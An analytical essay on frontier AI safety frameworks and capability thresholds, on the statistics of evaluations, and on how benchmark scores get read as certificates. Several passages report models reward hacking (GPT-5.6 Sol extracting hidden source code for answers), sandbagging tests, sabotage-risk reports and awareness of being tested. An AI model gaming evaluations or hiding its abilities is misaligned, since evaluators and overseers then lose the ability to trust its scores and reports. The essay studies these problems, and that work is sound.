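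At Anthropic, staff then write up the case in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether it succeeds. Before releasing the model, they must share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. OpenAI calls its decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

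The first CBRN threshold requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. For release, Anthropic must show that attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from the model consistently, for example through jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards). For security, it must show that most attackers could not steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The same two officers decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic sets no pass mark for the simulated attacks, explaining in a footnote that a principled one would depend on factors such as how well the company monitors misuse and how fast it can respond.

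If the safeguards aren't ready, the company may use interim measures that give the same assurance. If it can't, the policy requires it to withdraw the model or, where security is the problem, delete the weights. It must also stop training equally capable models until ASL-3 security is in place.

The only arithmetic step in this process is comparing a score with a cut-off, which in the troubleshooting example meant comparing 34 with 40.

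### When a test can't rule a danger out

Most of the proxies are rule-out evaluations. Suppose anyone able to guide a novice through building a weapon could also do well on a certain laboratory quiz. A model that does badly on the quiz then lacks the dangerous ability, but a model could do well without having it. OpenAI likewise says that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that the model has reached it.

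Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Say the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model that has it would do well on the test 95% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. After a poor result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%.

After a good result, it rises only to

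(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%.

A poor result is reassuring, but a good one leaves the evaluators unable to say whether the model is dangerous.

How reassuring a poor result is depends on how well the test elicits the model's abilities. If refusals or a badly built test harness meant that a dangerous model did well only 60% of the time, it would do well just as often as a harmless one, and a poor result would leave the chance that the tested model is dangerous at 10%. Anthropic therefore requires tests on versions of the model without safety training, with the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

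Evaluators can respond to an inconclusive result with harder and more expensive tests, such as trials with human participants, but these may be inconclusive too. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it will treat the model as having passed it. In a footnote, Anthropic warns that it may do this for a substantial period, with models that haven't been shown to be close to the threshold but that it can't clear to its own satisfaction.

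This default puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. That makes sense if a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary safeguard, but it also means that readers can't tell from the safeguards alone what the tests found.

### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic first used this default to activate ASL-3 in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The model's system card describes a trial in which people without specialist training had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had roughly estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

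The result was below Anthropic's own threshold, but the company activated ASL-3 anyway because the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. That caution was reasonable, since the ratio would have been nearly 2.9 if the group without the model had scored 22% instead of 25%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, raised scores to 42%, a ratio of 1.7, and stayed at ASL-2.

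Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It had not determined that the model had passed, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the set of people whom ASL-3 security has to stop from stealing the model's weights. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, which it defines as those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, repeats the reason in its changelog, which is that widespread access to an unguarded model is more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft. That may well be right, but someone told only that the model "met ASL-3"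 would not learn that the standard had just become easier to meet.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs for its user. A model counted as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level.

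OpenAI now describes the practice in general terms in its framework, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework uses numbered tiers, and a model is in the second CBRN tier if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because a developer that compared each new model with last year's might find only a small improvement every time, even as the total help kept growing. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons likewise uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

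Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has an intermediate stage. It sets an alert threshold below each of its "Critical Capability Levels" so that early-warning tests show when a model is approaching that level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought revisions within a few months might reach the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The alert threshold is a safety margin that outsiders can see, but it requires less than the other two companies did, since a developer can reach it without applying the full safeguards.

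The labels "ASL-3" and "High" indicate which safeguards apply, but not whether the developer found the dangerous ability or only failed to rule it out. The difference matters little to ordinary users, who get the same protections either way, but a regulator who wants to know how fast the danger is growing needs to know which it was. As models improve, more of them will do well on the tests used to rule out the ability, and the label alone will become less informative.

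### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic had more trouble with the risk that AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed the lower threshold for this risk if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

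The policy also let Anthropic rule out the threshold for any model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut only works while models fail such tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

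In May 2025, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule the danger out. It responded to doubt differently with Claude Opus 4.6, announcing that the threshold was not crossed and publishing extra evidence. The policy allows both responses, since "increasingly difficult" doesn't mean impossible. But it gives no figure for when difficult becomes impossible, so the verdict depended on what the two officers found convincing, and an outsider could not have worked it out from the policy and the test results.

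Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the old thresholds for AI research with a new one, which the company has since revised twice.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A second, higher threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. |
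| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but "progress" now clearly means what AI systems can do, and not how productive researchers are. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to rise further. |

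In the April revision, Anthropic responded to readers who had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" was ambiguous, since it could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years in one would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily produce that gain, because progress also depends on how much computing power they have.

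The July revision dealt with a harder case. In it, progress would have slowed to 3 times a year without AI tools, but the tools contribute another factor of 3, so the total is still 9 times. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with having no AI tools, since two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9. Yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress has not sped up and the trend may continue. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But applying the definition requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

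The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed within months. In February 2026, it applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to models that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists worldwide whose skills such a project would otherwise need, and the damage need only be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the new version is more specific about the skill but requires less harm, a model could cross one version and not the other.

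Anthropic publishes these changes and usually explains them, and revising a bad definition is better than keeping it. But a threshold is supposed to constrain a company even when it is under pressure to release a model, and it does this less well if the company can redefine it every few months.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Vague thresholds are a bigger problem when crossing one has serious consequences for the developer. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have to pay for very expensive protections or even pause. According to Williams and Freund, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy was that this created an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk. This can happen without anyone lying, because people with a model to release tend to interpret ambiguous results in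 their favor.

Anthropic puts most weight on a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, but the old policy committed Anthropic to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

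The argument depends on the assumptions that rivals would not slow down if Anthropic did and that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. Both may be true, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals could make the same argument, and if they all did, none would ever stop.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy retains capability thresholds. It lists four in a table, with Anthropic's own plans for each and its recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy tied a threshold to a named level of safeguards. In the new one, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about the risk. For the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights.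 For the threshold on automated AI research, the argument has to cover the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, and that it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. It accepts the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge Anthropic's own arguments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

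Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it admits that in many cases it won't know enough.

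### Losing the tripwire

Critics of version 3.0 focused on language that Anthropic had removed. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. In version 3.1, however, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

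Williams and Freund think the loss makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious, and it might have pushed others to act. They do not expect a risk report (the regular assessment that version 3.0 introduced) to prompt the same reaction if Anthropic releases the model anyway, even if the report calls the risk unacceptably high.

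The implied promise was that crossing a threshold would trigger a pause that anyone could see. A developer that pauses loses money and customers, so the public could take a pause seriously without reading any test results. A sentence in a long report is much less expensive for the developer, and few people will find it. The promise could have been useful even if Anthropic never paused, because a release without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach. Williams and Freund think such a breach would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators.

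They nevertheless came to see the change more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and its promise to do so had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

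They think this left Anthropic with three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. They add that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that the new reports also cover some models used only internally, which can be dangerous before any public release.

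Williams and Freund's reply is convincing about the promise. A promise that the company can set aside gives false comfort, and the text had always contained the escape clause. The reply is less convincing about what replaced the promise, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Williams and Freund concede much of this. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments in the same way without becoming more open in return.

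### A common hazard scale

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their own safety promises or found ways round them, and that no outside standard prevented this. On this view, a company's own policy will not bind it when it matters.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal with no named author, would stop developers from setting their own thresholds. It says AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, whereas AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

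Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

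A common scale would remove some of the problems that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. A developer could not redefine a level it was about to reach. Stronger safeguards would put a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its American rivals, though not its foreign ones, would have to meet the same standard. Outsiders could compare models across companies, which is difficult when one company reports "ASL-3", another "High" and a third "alert threshold reached".

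Measurement would still be a problem. The Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities largely by the amount of each radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels, which the proposal also takes as a model, mostly apply to organisms whose effects scientists have studied. Government evaluators of AI models would have to use the same sort of proxy tests as developers, and would get the same inconclusive results. Six months also looks short, given that Anthropic revised a single threshold twice in less than five months.

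The agencies could, however, decide in advance what happens when the tests are inconclusive. They might rule that a model belongs at a given hazard level until its developer has shown that it doesn't, which is how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4. Developers would then also have less incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, since they would gain nothing by leaving the question open. The proposal doesn't include such a rule. Without one, the examiners would have to judge each doubtful case themselves, as the companies' officers do now.

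## What a score measures and what changes it

Even if examiners shared a hazard scale, they would still have to compare test scores with cut-offs. A score such as 34% depends not only on the model but also on the harness, the budget, the tasks and the scorer. Changing one of these other factors sometimes reverses the order of two models.

### What the interval covers

The range of 25% to 43% around that 34% is calculated from the standard error. Each task gets a mark of 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. If the true success rate is p, a single mark has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent marks has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that last variance, about 0.047 for 34 successes in 100 tasks. The average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the margin is roughly 9 points either way. Halving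 the margin takes four times as many tasks. If the model had solved 136 of 400 tasks, which is also 34%, the interval would run from about 29% to 39% and would no longer include the 40% threshold.

Running the same tasks again helps much less. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 such tasks six times each, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives a margin of 4 points. The correct margin, which accounts for differences between tasks, is about 8 points, compared with 10 if each task were run only once.

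Reynolds (2026) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, where an AI judge marked 54 outputs from only 18 test items. When the analysis grouped the outputs by item, the intervals became very wide, and for four of the six kinds of label they could not show that the judge did better than one that always gave the same answer.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random draw from the work that matters and that every task is marked correctly. It doesn't account for the 12 refusals, a budget that ran out too soon, a broken task, or an answer that was in the model's training data. Adding tasks narrows the interval but doesn't reduce these errors, so a big test can produce a narrow interval around a wrong score.

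### Budget and harness

The token budget can affect a score more than sampling luck does. UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. OpenAI reports that raising the budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

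In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the institute then looked for the same effect elsewhere. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two cyber tests. They allowed ten to a thousand times the usual budget. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per task. In one condition it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved.

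Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but on a medical benchmark every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code. The condition with feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, since a hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but much less so for someone asking for medical advice.

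With a fixed token budget, agents also run out first on the longest tasks, because the number of tokens they need rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a low cap can hide part of the newer models' improvement.

The effect of the harness is less predictable. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered directly and in three harnesses. One let the model use simple tools in a loop, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. On average, these two lowered the share of safe answers by less than a percentage point. The third split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

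The third harness probably caused that drop by altering the questions. Most were multiple-choice, but the copies rarely saw the options, so they answered them as open-ended questions. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have concluded that the harness made the models less safe.

### The time horizon

METR's best-known score is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

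METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It estimates the rest. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the chance of success reaches 80% at tasks of half an hour, which is the model's 80% horizon.

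The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what could be done in two hours by a new hire who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. It also found that agents do worse on messier work.

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it fails for short tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

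The horizon also depends on the token budget. For the best models on UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

### Cheating and awareness of the test

A model can also earn credit through a shortcut, such as finding the hidden answers, without doing the task. Evaluators call this reward hacking. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacks, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

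METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
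| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure may penalise a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

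Models can also deliberately score below their ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would do this when given reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer, OpenAI, to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether its aims match its developers').

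The scores show that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag under those conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if it didn't suspect a test. A model that never mentions being tested may still suspect it. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested less, but warned, in remarks that Forkast quotes, that the model might be less aware of the test or might only be showing its awareness less.

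### The scorer

Much of METR's original test relied on automatic marking, which gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A result like that depends on the markers as well as the model.

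Safety tests have had this difficulty for longer, because no program can check whether an answer is harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026). They took five benchmarks, each with its own harmful prompts and AI scorer, and gave all the prompts to 13 open-source models. Each scorer then marked the same saved answers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

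The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of the answers to the benchmark's prompts unsafe. A second scorer labeled about 45% unsafe, and a third about 12%. The first scorer counted almost anything that looked like an answer, while the third required specific harmful details.

In the study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points compared with 9.9. This was true of only 8 of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks throughout, but the order in the middle was unstable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. This instability limits the rankings' usefulness, because buyers can usually tell the extremes apart without help and most need rankings for the models in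 between.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. They ranked models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was only 0.29. A model with a good privacy score on one benchmark may do badly on another that defines privacy differently.

Question format has a similar effect. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items usually changed the results by about 5 to 20 points. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, GPT-5.2 did best in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and don't show that the models behaved less safely in one format.

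### Pass or fail, or a graded mark

An evaluator who uses an AI judge also has to decide whether it should give a pass or fail or a mark on a scale. Reynolds argues that a bare pass or fail can hide why a model failed, since inability, refusal, a broken tool and a misread instruction all look the same. A graded scale can record partial success, but only if the judge recognises it. Reynolds tested three judge models, each with two levels of information, and none of the six combinations identified more than two of the eleven answers Reynolds had labelled partly successful. The combination with the best overall agreement never used that label. This was a small pilot with one person's labels as the standard, so it suggests that judges may miss partial success but doesn't reliably show how often.

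Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results don't favour either form. They measured how much each scorer's unsafe rate varied when the prompts changed. They left out ForbiddenQuestions because it marked nearly everything unsafe.

| Scorer | Form of mark | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Pass or fail | 5.6 points |
| HEx-PHI | 1 to 5 | 9.0 points |
| HarmEval | Pass or fail | 13.9 points |
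| StrongREJECT | 0 to 1 | 14.2 points |

The two steadiest scorers use explicit rules about what counts as harmful, while HarmEval uses a looser test of whether an answer raises ethical concerns. The scorers also differ in their judge models and instructions, and the study converted the 1-to-5 marks into a binary result, so it can't isolate the effect of the scale. But it suggests that a clear rule matters more than the number of grades.

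An October 2026 experiment in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It used a wargame in which players propose actions, a referee sets a target, and a 20-sided die decides whether each action succeeds. AI judges ruled on 378 actions twice, using the same dice rolls both times. When the judges could only adjust a target from the rulebook, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of the outcomes the second time and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 6.1%. When they set the target themselves, the figures were 15.9% and 13.5%. Replacing one judge with the other added only about 3 percentage points to this disagreement. Epstein hasn't shown that judges behave the same way when they grade AI work, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

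Turning grades into a pass or fail also makes the result sensitive to small differences near the cut-off. If grades of 4 and 5 count as unsafe, a judge's wavering between 3 and 4 can change the verdict, but wavering between 1 and 2 can't. Keeping the original grades lets a reader see how many answers were near the cut-off.

### Weights and averages

Aggregation requires a decision about how much each task counts. Suppose two models take a test with 80 short tasks and 20 long ones.

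| | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved | Each task counts equally | Each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 55% |
| Model B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 74% | 65% |

Model A wins if every task has equal weight, and Model B wins if the group of short tasks and the group of long tasks have equal weight. A company with a steady supply of small jobs could reasonably prefer the first method. A regulator worried about long, unsupervised cyberattacks would be better off with the second, or with the long tasks alone. Weighting every task equally makes the result depend on how many tasks of each kind the suite happens to include, so it isn't a neutral choice. Long tasks are scarce. The cyber suite in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has only six that take an expert eight hours or more.

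Large changes can also cancel out in an average. In the harness that split up the questions, Gringras found that Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on sycophancy while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, an average gain of one point. Epstein found the same effect in individual rulings. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8.

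Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfectly reliable), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is too wide to show that the combined score is worthless, but a developer has little reason to base a release decision on it.

### Why evaluators still need scores

Researchers could find these problems because the results were numbers they could recalculate. They couldn't have used a different scorer to recalculate a description such as "the model is fairly capable at long tasks". METR publishes its data and analysis code, and in March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

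*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the models similarly can distort each score and still leave the trend almost intact.

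UK AISI limits its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, but without it the best models would succeed so often that their time horizons would be impossible to calculate. In February 2026, the institute estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. METR's separate set of software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

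However, some choices do change the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million. A low cap affects newer models more, so the error no longer cancels out.

The right setup therefore depends on the claim. OpenAI recommends a shared harness and budget for comparing models, and the strongest credible setup for finding out what one model can do. A low budget cap is reasonable for a trend line, but the same result is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the test stopped the model early.

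A single sentence can state both a score and its conditions. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given AISI's own setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in its suite. Reporting only "16 minutes" would be shorter, but readers couldn't tell which changes would make the number out of date.

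## How scores and labels come to be read as certificates

When people repeat a score without its conditions, others can easily take it as assurance that someone competent has checked and approved the system. Only a certificate gives that assurance, and most AI evaluators don't issue certificates.

### What a certificate has that a score lacks

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines certification as a "third-party attestation", meaning that a body independent of both the seller and the buyer formally states that something meets specified requirements. To be useful, the statement must also make clear what it covers, how long it lasts and what happens if it turns out to be wrong. A benchmark score or a phrase such as "tested by NIST" leaves most of this open.

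| Part of a certificate | What it settles | In a benchmark score | In a "tested by" statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The requirements, and what counts as meeting them | A set of tasks, usually with no pass level | Usually missing |
| Recognised body | Who may judge, and who checks the judge | Often anybody can run the test | A name, though that body may have approved nothing |
| Scope | Which product, version and use | One version under one harness and budget | Usually missing |
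| Duration | When the statement lapses, and who rechecks the product before then | A test date at best | Usually missing |
| Withdrawal | When the body must cancel the statement, and how the public finds out | Nothing to cancel | Nothing to cancel |
| Liability | Who answers for a wrong statement | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the work behind one certification label, the Digital Trust Label, which the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative developed for online services. Outside auditors check a service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A separate committee reviews their report, and the company has to fix any failings before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. No official label for AI is internationally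 accepted yet, according to *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026).

### How a number turns into an assurance

Suppose an evaluator finds in November that version 2 of a coding agent cheated in 4% of its runs on 25 software scenarios, the third-lowest rate among 20 agents. The developer's website shortens this to "cheats only 4% of the time", without mentioning the scenarios tested. By spring, customers are using version 3, but the website still shows the version 2 figure without its date.

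A salesperson then calls the product "a top-three agent for honesty". That turns a rank into a claim about quality, but if all 20 agents cheat too often, so does the one in third place. An agent's rank can also fall when a competitor releases something better, without the agent changing. Next, the evaluator's logo appears on a brochure beside the words "independently tested". Finally, a customer's lawyers add a contract term requiring the supplier to stay in the top five.

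Somebody who reads the brochure may now believe that an independent body has approved the current product for honest work in general, even though nobody has invented a result. The evaluator reported only on an older version in 25 scenarios. Each of these changes has happened before with other products.

### Face recognition, website seals, implants and bonds

NIST has tested face recognition algorithms for more than twenty years. Developers submit an algorithm, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see and publishes the error rates. Its tables cover many kinds of photograph and two kinds of error (matching two different people, and failing to match two pictures of the same person), so several vendors can truthfully advertise a first place at the same time. A vendor's product may also use a different algorithm from the one it submitted. NIST's reports carry a notice that naming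 a product does not imply endorsement, and federal regulations forbid advertising that suggests NIST's approval.

In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised its software as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In its complaint, the FTC compared these claims with NIST's results, in which the algorithms IntelliVision had submitted were not among the hundred best and had error rates that varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled, and the order bars it from making such claims unless competent and reliable testing supports them. The FTC could check the advertising because NIST had published detailed scores. If NIST had published only a list of algorithms that passed, IntelliVision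 might have been on it.

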